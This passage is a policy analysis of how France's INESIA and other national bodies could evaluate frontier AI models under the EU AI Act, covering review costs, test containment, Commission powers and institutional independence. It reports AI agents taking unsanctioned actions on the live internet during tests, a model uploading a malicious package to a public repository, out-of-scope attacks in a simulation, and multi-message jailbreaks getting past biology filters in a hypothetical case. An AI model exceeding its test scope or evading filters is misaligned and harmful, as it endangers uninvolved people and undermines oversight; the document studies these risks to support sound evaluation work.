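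If all 36 people at the AI Office worked in teams of six for four months at a time, as Apollo's team did at OpenAI, they could complete 18 such assessments a year. They also have to read developers' reports and enforce the law, so the real number would be much lower.

The table gives a rough estimate of what it takes to review one model at each depth. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any institute. A month means 20 working days.

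| Depth of review | People and time | Person-months | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | 3 people, 1 week | 0.75 | Negligible |
| Reanalyse the results | 4 people, 4 weeks | 4 | $10,000 |
| Rerun the tests | 6 people, 6 weeks | 9 | $67,000–172,000 |
| Design new tests | 8 people, 6 months | 48 | $202,000–515,000 |

The reanalysis figure assumes that an AI reads 5,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each four times, at $5 per million tokens. The rerun figure assumes 40 runs of each of ten difficult agent tasks, at $168 to $429 a run. Those prices are the median costs of the two Astra models on AISI's Zero Energy range. Forty runs give a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. New tests need three times as many runs because their first versions usually have faults. Sets of simple questions would cost far less.

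If each person-month costs $12,000, designing new tests for one model would cost about $780,000 to $1.1 million, not including buildings or secure networks. CAISI's whole annual allocation would pay for roughly nine to thirteen such projects.

A national body with 12 evaluators who spend half their time on research and maintaining tools has 72 person-months a year for reviews. It could read 20 safety assessments, reanalyse the results for two models and design new tests for one, which would take 71 person-months in total. The remaining person-month would not be enough for a rerun.

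AI can speed up the reading of transcripts, but it can't yet replace human reviewers. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on AI agents and spent 18 person-days on site, less than a quarter of the time allotted to reanalysis in the table. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A human has to check at least the passages that a conclusion depends on.

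Time can limit a review more than money does. Six people with one week of access have 30 person-days, compared with the table's estimate of 180 for a rerun. Hiring 30 more evaluators for that week wouldn't solve the problem, because they would all be waiting for the same test software to work. The body has to build and debug its tests on older models beforehand, which is another reason for Sportisse's test benches.

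A model needs more than one review over its lifetime. AISI lists several reasons to test again after release, including major updates, new tools such as web search, and outside advances that help users get more out of a model. A body that budgets for only one review of each model will soon be relying on old results.

In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a call to establish an EU evaluation capacity covering cybersecurity. It expects the capacity to be operational in 2027.

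### Keeping tests off the live internet

A test of hacking skills can harm uninvolved people. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs (95% interval roughly 4% to 14%). If a national body made 40 runs under the same conditions, each with an 8% risk, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 97%. A body that reruns dangerous tests should therefore plan for an agent trying to leave the test, even if the first few runs go well.

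Developers have had the same problem. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in September that faulty test set-ups had given four of its models access to the open internet, and that one of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A developer that lends such a model to an evaluation body needs to know that the body can contain it.

The safest place to test a model is a laboratory with no outside connection, but this works only if the body has the model's weights. It can test Kimi K3 this way because anyone can download the weights. Claude and GPT models normally run on their developers' servers or a cloud provider's, so the laboratory needs a connection to those servers. The body can block all other connections, give the agent no real passwords, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. A member of staff should be able to stop every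 run at once, and someone who didn't build the network should check it before the first run. Even experienced testers get such details wrong, as AISI later did with a router on Zero Energy.

AISI ran its September tests in a simulation, so GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks hit only simulated targets. Testers can reduce the risk that a model notices it is in a simulation by adding local copies of websites and software to make it more convincing. The estimates above leave out the time and money this takes.

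A small country may not want to build such a laboratory. The Commission has announced that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, will create a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. Until a national body can use that platform or one of its own, it can begin with tests that give the model no tools, such as written questions about biology. A model that can only write text to the tester can't attack a website, though its answers may still be dangerous and need careful storage.

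## What does EU law let a national body do?

Under EU law, a national body may test any model it can obtain and may publish its findings, but it can't force a developer to give it access or to fix or withdraw a model. Only the European Commission has those powers over general-purpose models. A French body's finding about a model from OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore not binding on anyone unless the Commission takes it up, which the Commission usually doesn't have to do.

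### Who supervises models and who supervises systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system built on it. GPT-6 Astra is a model, which OpenAI turns into a system, ChatGPT, by adding an interface, tools and filters. An appointment assistant that a hospital runs on the same model is also a system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the duties of model developers. The Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems.

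Each member state must also have a notifying authority, which approves and monitors certifiers. These two kinds of authority are the "national competent authorities", and the Act gives several rights only to them. INESIA, which has no legal personality, is not one of these authorities. A French law requiring developers to give INESIA access to their models, so that it could check whether they meet their systemic-risk duties, would probably conflict with the Commission's exclusive powers.

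The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left Article 88 as it was but changed Article 75, which covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The original version, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024), gave the AI Office powers to monitor and supervise these systems. The new version, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office their only supervisor. It also covers systems built on a model from another company in the same group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

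National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when one company makes both the system and the model it is built on. These include systems related to products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and banks.

| What a national body tests | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the model | Commission |
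| ChatGPT | Commission, because OpenAI makes the model and the system |
| Mistral's own chatbot | Commission, for the same reason |
| A tutoring app that a French start-up builds on Claude | French authority for the app, Commission for Claude |
| A medical device that Google builds on Gemini | National authority for the device, Commission for Gemini |

The legislators wanted more coherent supervision, according to recital 31 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The downside is that national authorities have no direct power over the chatbots that most people use, including the French one.

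A finding about the tutoring app could have binding effects without action by the Commission. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority provisionally bans the system in its country. The ban counts as justified across the EU if neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months. INESIA can supply the evidence that starts this process. A national body also needs no special status to complain to the authority, because Article 85 lets anyone do so.

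This is of limited use for the most serious risks, because the authority has to find a breach of the Act and the duties for high-risk systems only start to apply in December 2027. Until then, the start-up would have few duties to breach.

### What the Commission can demand of a developer

The Commission usually begins by asking for information. Under Article 91, it may demand the documents that developers have to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could use this power to demand details that a national body can only request, such as the results of every batch of tests.

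If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface (API) or other technical means, including source code. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

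The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies how deep that access can go, which the Act itself doesn't do. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. Access may include every level that the developer's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand the weights just to check whether a chatbot labels itself as AI.

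The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes for access, so a developer can't grant access and then limit requests below those minimums. Developers must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. The developer could use those logs to read the test questions and train its filters to block those exact requests, or to recognise the evaluators' account and treat it differently. But without the developer's logs, the evaluators would have to rely on their own if an agent escaped from the test.

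The power may not extend to work like METR's inside Anthropic, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission could argue that a model is no longer a prototype once a company uses it every day to write its code. The company would disagree, and it isn't clear who would win.

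Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can request risk mitigation only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. INESIA's own tests, however good, don't meet this condition. They can lead the Commission to evaluate a model, but the Commission or its appointed experts would then have to produce their own evidence.

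The developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld or misstated information, refused access, or ignored a measure under Article 93.

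The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before the developer has fully answered it.

A developer might challenge this power in court. The Act's articles on model supervision don't mention interim measures, and the provisions on which the Commission based the regulation authorise it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. The developer could argue that keeping a model off the market falls under neither. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only specifies when it may do so. Article 101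 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to fine the developer for the underlying infringement.

The Commission has some stronger powers over AI systems than over AI models. For ChatGPT, it can inspect business premises in the EU, question staff, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The articles on models contain no comparable inspection power.

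### Enforcement to date

From August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies. Such requests are the mildest of its powers, and receiving one doesn't necessarily mean a company is under suspicion. The AI Office had a team of 36, roughly one person for each company.

The requests have a legal effect even if nothing follows soon. The Commission normally has five years to fine a developer for an infringement, and a request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years in most cases. Some of the companies may not yet have much to comply with, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

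A national body doesn't get to read the replies. Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. But according to the European Commission, developers must provide their models' technical documentation on request to the AI Office and to national competent authorities. This documentation includes the results of the developer's evaluations, so a French regulator advised by INESIA could ask for those results. If the developer refused, only the Commission could enforce the duty.

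Article 55 obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It doesn't give ENISA a right to test anything, so it can't fully explain ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, although some press reports attributed the access to it. Article 92 does create a right of access, but only for the Commission and the experts it appoints.

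The timing also suggests that the arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic agreed in principle in June, when the Commission couldn't yet compel anyone, and OpenAI had already given ENISA an earlier model. The new powers may well have encouraged both companies to finish the talks. But voluntary access is less secure than access ordered by the Commission, because the company can end it without risking a fine. INESIA shouldn't treat ENISA's access as a legal precedent for its own.

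### Routes from a national finding to the Commission

The routes differ mainly in who may use them and whether the Commission has to answer.

| Route | Who may use it | What it requires | Must the Commission respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Anyone can inform the scientific panel, but only the panel can issue the alert | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model qualifies as posing systemic risk | It may act, but Article 90 sets no deadline |
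| Request to use the powers over models (Article 88(2)) | Market surveillance authorities | The request must be necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own tasks | Article 88 sets no duty or deadline |
| Request about a system that the AI Office supervises (Article 75(2a)) | Market surveillance authorities | Well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement | Yes, within four months, though it may decline with reasons |
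| Appointment as independent expert (Article 92(2)) | Experts whom the Commission selects | Expertise, independence from developers and good security | It decides whether to appoint anyone |
| Testing support structure (Article 84) | Bodies that the Commission designates | Designation | It must designate at least one, but no particular body |
| National security work (Article 2(3)) | Member states | A genuine national security purpose | No |

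INESIA could already send the scientific panel its report and transcripts and ask for an alert. In an alert, the panel must give reasons and describe the facts, and it may include information it gathered itself. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer, which would help it check a national body's claims. Panel members may not take instructions from anyone, so the French government couldn't order an alert even if a researcher from Inria sat on the panel.

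The risk has to exist at EU level, so a body that finds a filter weak only in French should explain that a criminal anywhere can translate a request into French.

The Commission may investigate a systemic risk without an alert, so INESIA could write to the AI Office directly. An alert would reach more people, though, because the AI Office has to inform the AI Board before it acts on one, and tell the Board about any measures it takes. The Board can give the Commission an opinion, and member states can send the Board theirs. If the AI Office did nothing about a French finding, the French representative could ask why in front of the other 26 member states' representatives.

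The request under Article 88(2) suits a narrower problem. For example, a French authority investigating a medical triage app might suspect that the fault lies in the underlying American model. It would then meet the article's requirement that it need the Commission's powers to do its own job. It would be harder to argue that the authority needs them to investigate bioweapons, since its job is to supervise systems. For high-risk systems, Article 75(3) gives the authority a better option. If it can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office must, within 30 days, supply the information that the Office considers relevant.

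Article 75(2a), with its four-month deadline, imposes the firmest duty to respond in the table, but it applies to systems such as ChatGPT and not to the underlying model. A weak biological filter might be evidence that OpenAI had neglected its duties as a model developer, yet not breach any rule for chatbots. A request under Article 75(2a) is better suited to, for example, a chatbot that produces intimate images of real people without their consent, which the Act prohibits from December 2026.

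Designation as a testing support structure under Article 84 would suit LNE. These structures test products for authorities, develop methods, and give independent technical or scientific advice to the Board, the Commission and market surveillance authorities. This would give LNE a standing role in European supervision, but others would choose the questions. The designation wouldn't let LNE investigate a model on its own initiative.

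Under Article 2(3), the Act doesn't affect member states' responsibility for national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. ANSSI could therefore test whether a model helps attackers break into French ministries, and the government could ban the model from its own networks without the Commission's approval. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a government can't exempt itself from EU law merely by invoking national security, so France couldn't exempt ordinary market supervision by calling it national security. The exemption also gives France no power to make an American company hand over a model. And if ANSSI classified its findings, the Commission would have trouble using them against a developer, because the developer is entitled to see the evidence.

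Companies can also bring a national body's published findings to the AI Office. Under Article 89, a firm that builds products on someone else's model may complain to the office about the developer, and it could take the facts it needs from the national body's report. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the firm before closing them. A national body has no such right.

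### Could a public institute be the Commission's expert?

An appointment under Article 92 would give a national body the best access available in Europe. The regulation appears to allow such an appointment. Its Article 3 requires the Commission to look at an expert's ownership, governance, management and staff, which makes little sense unless organisations can be experts. Experts must be independent of developers, but neither the Act nor the regulation requires them to be independent of a government. INESIA couldn't be appointed in its own name because it isn't a legal entity, but Inria or LNE could.

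The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as experts directly. It can also choose experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures, or publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a list of those who qualify. An Inria researcher on the panel could therefore be working for the Commission within days, while Inria itself would have to answer a call or bid for a contract.

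Independence is the harder test. The Commission must take into account:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission

The second item could be a problem for almost any competent evaluator. A body normally signs a contract with the developer to get access to an unreleased model, and even an ordinary paid account involves one. If any contract ruled an expert out, the Commission could appoint only people who had never used the models they were supposed to evaluate.

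The wording doesn't require that result. The Commission only has to "take into account" contracts, so it can treat an unpaid access agreement differently from a consultancy fee. A developer could still raise the issue, because it may submit reasoned observations about the experts evaluating its model. The Commission may dismiss an expert if those observations prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. A simple access agreement probably wouldn't prove that.

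Private evaluators have more ties to developers to explain than public institutes do. If Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI ends in March 2027, for example, the contract will remain within the minimum look-back period until March 2028. The look-back rule therefore gives public institutes an advantage over the firms that know the models best.

Some of INESIA's members would find it harder than others to show that they are independent of AI providers. LNE is in the business of testing products, so its customers may include companies that provide AI systems. Inria may share researchers or funding with developers. Under the Act, a public body is itself a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. This could apply to a research institute or a government digital service. ANSSI probably has the fewest commercial ties. For an evaluation of Mistral, the Commission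 would also have to consider the French state's position, because Bpifrance, the public investment bank, has invested in the company.

A body that wants to be eligible should take no money from developers and keep a public register of its contracts with them. It should start now, since the Commission will look back at least a year.

It is strange to count earlier work for the Commission against an expert, because the field is small and a rule that discouraged the Commission from using the same good team twice would be harmful. The aim may be to stop a firm from depending on the Commission for work, or from reviewing its own earlier results.

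An appointed body would also give up some freedom. It must protect confidential information, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and delete the data once it no longer needs it for the original purpose. INESIA couldn't add the transcripts to its own library and replicate the tests two years later. It also couldn't simply pass them to AISI. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" under suitable agreements, but AISI isn't a regulator. A body that wants to publish its results should complete its own tests, using its own access, before it accepts an appointment.

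The AI Office can borrow experts and investigators from national competent authorities more easily when it supervises AI systems than when it supervises AI models. Article 75a expressly provides for such borrowing when the Office supervises systems, but the Act's articles on models contain no equivalent.

### Would the developer see the body's papers?

A developer facing a fine has a right to see the Commission's file. This matters to a national body because its report may contain test questions, descriptions of dangerous biology, or remarks that a foreign institute expected to stay private.

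Under Article 8 of the regulation, this right doesn't extend to confidential information, correspondence and internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel, the competent authorities of member states and "other competent authorities". INESIA is not a competent authority under the AI Act. ANSSI might argue that it is one of these "other competent authorities" because it has official responsibilities for cybersecurity, but the regulation doesn't define the term. Inria and LNE would have a weaker case.

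A body that sends its report without being asked has less protection from disclosure. Under Article 9, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees that the Commission may give access to them under the rules in Article 8. INESIA could ask a French market surveillance authority to send the report instead. The authority's letter to the Commission would be protected correspondence, but it is less certain that INESIA's report would be protected as an attachment.

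When the Commission discloses its evidence, the developer receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the full file, and they may not show it to the developer. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if the likely harm to the party that submitted it outweighs its importance for the defence.

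The Commission may disclose even a competent authority's documents if it needs them to prove an infringement. A national body should therefore write its report so that disclosure would do no harm. It could put the exact test questions and any dangerous biological details in a separate annex, mark them as confidential and explain why. If the Commission asks it to mark and justify confidential material and it doesn't, the Commission may treat the whole document as non-confidential.

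### One finding from Paris to a Commission decision

Suppose a developer claims in its system card that its filters stop at least 99% of dangerous biology requests. A team at Inria, working for INESIA, sends 400 such requests through an ordinary paid account, and 24 of them get a harmful answer. The failure rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 9%, so the claim looks wrong for requests like these.

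The team tells the developer first. Repairing the filter within a week would make the public safer long before any authority could act. But this developer replies that the team's requests are unrealistic and changes nothing.

INESIA has no legal power to go further. It sends the scientific panel its report, the graded transcripts and an annex of confidential test questions. The panel's experts reread the 24 answers and decide that 15 are harmless, which leaves 9 failures. The failure rate falls to about 2%, but the interval, from about 1.2% to 4.2%, is still above the 1% that the developer claimed. The panel issues a qualified alert. The panel would have been in a much weaker position if INESIA had kept only the scores.

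The AI Office informs the Board and sends the developer a request for information under Article 91. It asks how many test requests the developer used, who wrote them, and whether it ran other batches. The developer's answer shows that all its test requests were single questions, while Inria's team spread its requests over several messages. Both percentages may therefore be accurate, although the developer's claim gave a false impression.

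This still doesn't settle whether the developer broke the law. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't require filters to stop 99% of requests. The Commission therefore has to know whether the answers that get through would help someone make a weapon.

After consulting the Board, the Commission decides to evaluate the model. It requires the developer to provide access to both the product as sold and a version without safeguards, to allow a minimum number of requests per hour, and to stop logging the tests. It appoints a team that had no part in the French work. The regulation doesn't forbid the Commission from appointing Inria, but the developer would have complained that Inria was checking its own finding. The new team sends 2,000 requests, and 110 succeed (5.5%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 6.5%). Biologists judge that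 some of the answers would save a skilled person months of work.

The Commission now has grounds to request mitigation measures under Article 93. It must first give the developer a chance to respond, normally for at least 10 working days, under general EU market surveillance rules that also apply here. The developer could offer to retrain its filters on longer conversations and let the Commission's experts test them again. If the Commission accepted, it could make the offer binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action.

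Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then gets the documents mentioned in the findings, and its outside advisers can see the file. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It might argue that the Commission's requests were unlike those of real users, that the Commission's biologists overrated the answers, or that it did not act intentionally or negligently. The Commission must consider these points before it decides. The developer can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

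The developer would find it harder to defend itself if it had answered the Article 91 request with the 99% figure while knowing that internal tests had given worse results. Supplying misleading information is a separate ground for a fine, and the Commission could prove it without settling any dispute about biology.

If the answers had been dangerous enough, the Commission could have considered interim measures as soon as it had prima facie evidence of an infringement. Otherwise the case would take about eight months, with six weeks for the panel, six for the information request, three months for the evaluation and two for the hearing and decision. These are guesses, and the real process could take longer. The model might be replaced before the case ended, as Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in less than three months. The Commission could still fine the developer for the old model,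 but an order to improve the filters would have to cover whichever model was then on sale.

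## What mandate, legal status and independence does the body need?

A national body needs the legal capacity to sign contracts, a duty to keep secrets, a right to publish, and protection for its head against dismissal over an unwelcome finding. It does not need the power to compel developers if it can refer cases to an authority that has it. Each existing body lacks something on this list, and INESIA lacks most of it.

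### Four legal forms

| | INESIA (France) | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AESIA (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Federation without legal personality | Part of a ministry | Unit of a standards agency, NIST | State agency with legal personality |
| Can it compel information? | No | No | No | Yes, about AI systems it supervises |
| Who signs a confidentiality agreement? | A member or the state | The ministry | NIST | The agency |
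| Can it hold state secrets? | Through ANSSI | Yes | Yes | Not part of its usual work |
| Can it publish against a minister's wishes? | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | Some autonomy, but a state secretary chairs it |
| Whom would a developer sue? | The state, Inria or LNE | The secretary of state | The US government | The agency |

When France launched INESIA, LeMagIT reported that it had no legal status of its own. The magazine's account of the plan for 2026 and 2027 mentions no change and names the same two departments in charge. A developer that wants to lend INESIA a model therefore has to sign with somebody else. Inria and LNE are public establishments and can sign for themselves, while the state signs for ANSSI and PEReN, which are government services. If a developer lent a model to Inria under an agreement that named only Inria, the Inria team couldn't show the transcripts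 to a colleague at PEReN, even though both were working for INESIA.

France could fix this without a new act of parliament. A 2011 law lets public bodies form a *groupement d'intérêt public*, a joint entity with its own legal personality, by signing an agreement that the state approves. Such an entity could sign one confidentiality agreement on behalf of all four members.

Being inside a ministry gives the British institute a large budget, security-cleared staff and direct contact with ministers. But ministers can also change its purpose without a vote in Parliament. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it put the emphasis on national security and crime, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) points out. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced a plan to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, but two years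 later it was still part of the technology department.

The American institute is even easier to change. In March 2025 Brookings described it as a temporary arrangement within NIST and urged Congress to authorise it permanently, which could at least have fixed its mission in statute. Representative Jay Obernolte and others had tried this through an appropriations bill in 2024, and he promised to try again. In August 2026 Congress was still weighing various measures on the most advanced AI, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Meanwhile the administration renamed the institute twice and forced out a director after four days.

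Spain's AESIA has its own legal personality and budget. As a supervisor, it can demand documents from a company that sells, for example, a recruitment tool in Spain. The AI Act also requires authorities like AESIA to act independently and impartially, a duty that doesn't cover INESIA. But under the 2023 decree that set up AESIA, the state secretary responsible for AI chairs it, so legal personality hasn't separated it from the government. It also has no powers over general-purpose models, which only the Commission supervises.

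None of these forms guarantees that a developer's secrets will stay confidential, because citizens can request documents from public bodies. French, British and American law all exempt trade secrets and national security material, so a body can give developers reasonable assurance. It should mark confidential material when it receives it rather than wait for a request.

Whether a body can publish against a developer's wishes depends mostly on what it signed. Even the terms of an ordinary paid account commonly forbid customers from getting around the safeguards. A reviewer who tests jailbreaks through such an account may be breaking the contract, and the developer could close the account during the test. The body should ask for written permission that lets it run these tests without giving the developer a right to approve the results. A statute could protect public bodies that test in good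 faith from breach-of-contract claims.

### Powers that INESIA's members already hold

ANSSI is a regulator as well as a source of expertise. ANSSI's *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026) lists the regulation of cybersecurity organisations, products and services among its five missions. Since 2023, French law has required software publishers to notify ANSSI of significant vulnerabilities in their products. If a publisher doesn't warn its users, ANSSI can order it to do so or can make the vulnerability public.

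A flaw that let one chatbot customer read another's conversations would probably fall under this law. It is less clear whether a jailbreak would. When a user persuades a model to explain how to make a poison, nobody has broken into the developer's software, and the developer could argue that the model has a behavioural problem rather than a security vulnerability.

ANSSI may soon get more powers. In November 2026 French deputies adopted a cybersecurity bill that transposes the EU's NIS2 directive, according to Alliancy's *Menace cyber “grave et inédite”, Lecornu fait passer la protection de l’État*. Deputies and senators still had to agree on a joint text and hold a final vote. About 15,000 organisations would have to meet security requirements and report incidents within 24 hours, and the most critical could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. In committee, deputies extended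 the bill to software publishers, so it could cover companies that develop AI tools, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. ANSSI would enforce these requirements, so a developer that shared its weaknesses with INESIA would be sharing them with an agency that could inspect it, the same conflict of roles as in Germany.

PEReN has a narrower power. An October 2021 law lets it automatically collect publicly accessible data from online platforms to experiment with regulatory tools. It can also work for regulators, such as the data protection or competition authority, and analyse material they obtained with their own powers. This gives it access to documents it couldn't demand itself. Inria and LNE have no comparable powers and depend on research partnerships and contracts.

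INESIA can't combine its members' legal powers, because each member has to use its own powers within its own field. French courts annul a decision if an authority used a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for, so ANSSI couldn't use its cybersecurity powers to demand a developer's biology results and hand them to Inria. The members can share methods, staff and published results.

### The legal weight of an opinion

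An INESIA opinion is not binding, but a court or regulator can use it as evidence. French administrative courts and the EU courts accept most kinds of evidence and decide how much weight to give them. The EU courts consider who wrote a document, in what circumstances and for whom, and whether it seems sound and reliable. A signed report with the test conditions and transcripts will therefore count for more than a press release reporting the same score.

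Even a good report may prove less than its writers hope. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much about a model outside the specific test settings. A judge might accept that a chatbot gave harmful answers to 24 of 400 requests but not that it is dangerous in ordinary use. The report should state the count and the inference separately, so that a judge who rejects the inference can still accept the count.

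Developers can't normally challenge an opinion that only prepares another authority's decision. If a French regulator banned a tutoring app because of an INESIA report, the company would contest the ban and criticise the report as part of that case. A published opinion is different because a company can lose customers over it before any authority makes a decision.

In *Fairvesta* (2016), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that a company can challenge a regulator's warning even if the warning imposes no obligations. The warning must be likely to have significant effects, especially economic ones, or aim to influence people's behaviour significantly. In this case, the financial markets regulator had publicly warned savers about property investments sold by the Fairvesta group. The court rejected Fairvesta's challenge on the merits.

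In *GISTI* (2020), an immigrants' rights association challenged a border police note that recommended treating Guinean birth certificates unfavourably. The court accepted that people can challenge a public authority's document of general scope, even a non-binding one, if it is likely to significantly affect the rights or situation of people other than the officials who apply it. It then rejected the association's challenge on the merits.

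An INESIA guide that told ministries how to choose AI models could fall under *GISTI*. A report on a single named model fits neither decision exactly, because INESIA isn't a regulator and the report isn't of general scope. A French court would probably hear a developer's challenge to such a report anyway, because a finding that the developer's filters don't work can harm its reputation. In 2019 the Conseil d'État let the politician Marine Le Pen challenge an ethics authority's published remarks on her declaration of assets, partly because they could harm her reputation.

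The judge would allow for INESIA's technical discretion but could annul a report that rested on a factual error, such as counting harmless answers as harmful. INESIA could defend its report much better if it had sent the developer the disputed answers before publication, recorded the reply and corrected the count. It should also keep its transcripts for at least the period allowed for bringing a case, normally two months, and preferably much longer.

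Developers could claim damages too. In a 2007 case, a Finnish official had said on television that an Italian company's vehicle lifts were dangerous. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state can be liable for such a statement if the audience could reasonably take it for an official position. INESIA can't be sued, so a developer would have to sue the state, Inria or LNE, depending on who published the finding. A member that bears this risk alone may become more cautious than the others, which is another reason to settle in advance who signs each report.

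American law protects CAISI better. US courts normally review only final agency actions that have legal consequences, which a test report rarely has, and the federal government has kept its immunity from libel claims. EU law also excludes opinions and recommendations from actions for annulment. A developer might therefore be able to challenge a French evaluation body's report in court, but not the same report if the AI Office had issued it.

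### Independence from developers, ministers and industrial policy

A body is independent of developers if they don't fund it, choose its staff or edit its findings. It is independent of the government if no minister can suppress a finding or dismiss the person who signed it. It also needs to be independent of national industrial policy, meaning that officials responsible for the success of the country's AI companies have no say in which models it tests or how it describes them.

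INESIA is most independent in its funding, since the French state pays for most of its work. Its independence from developers may come under more pressure as it seeks access to their models. Bruno Sportisse, Inria's head, wants "more intimate" relations with the companies that design models, according to Alliancy. *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), a note from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a government advisory council, calls for a public-private European evaluation ecosystem built around INESIA and leading AI laboratories in Europe. The council has a good reason for proposing this, since it thinks France knows far less about the strongest models than Britain, the United States and China do. But the companies in that ecosystem could end up helping to design the tests of their own models.

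INESIA has little formal protection from the government. Two departments, the SGDSN and the DGE, steer it. The SGDSN also prepares the president's defence councils, including the one on AI in October 2026. That brings INESIA close to secrets it may need, but also makes it easier for officials to treat an awkward report as a matter of state. The DGE works to help French companies grow.

The food and health agency ANSES offers a better model. It has its own legal personality, and the law requires it to publish its opinions. A similar rule could require INESIA to publish each report 30 days after completing it. A minister could withhold specific passages only on national security grounds, and would have to announce having done so. This would let the minister remove instructions for carrying out an attack, but not secretly suppress the finding that the attack works.

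### A French review of Mistral

Suppose INESIA wants to compare Mistral's latest model with two American competitors. The French state is an investor in Mistral and one of its important customers. In June 2026 the government began rolling out a Mistral-powered assistant to one million of its 2.6 million state employees, at a cost of about €700,000. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that France couldn't rely on tools developed by foreign powers, according to Boursorama's *La France veut accélérer dans l'IA* (2026). Days earlier, Washington had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

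Some of INESIA's members and partners have closer ties to the company's products. ANSSI guarantees the security level of the cloud that hosts the assistant, according to CommentCaMarche's *Pour une IA souveraine, le Gouvernement déploie son ChatGPT français dans l'administration* (2026). The guarantee covers the cloud, not the model, so the conflict is fairly small. AMIAD, the armed forces' AI agency, has a more serious conflict. It manages the ministry's agreement with Mistral to supply generative AI to all the armed forces, according to Clubic's *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (2026), and INESIA's members also draw on AMIAD for their SEPIA project.

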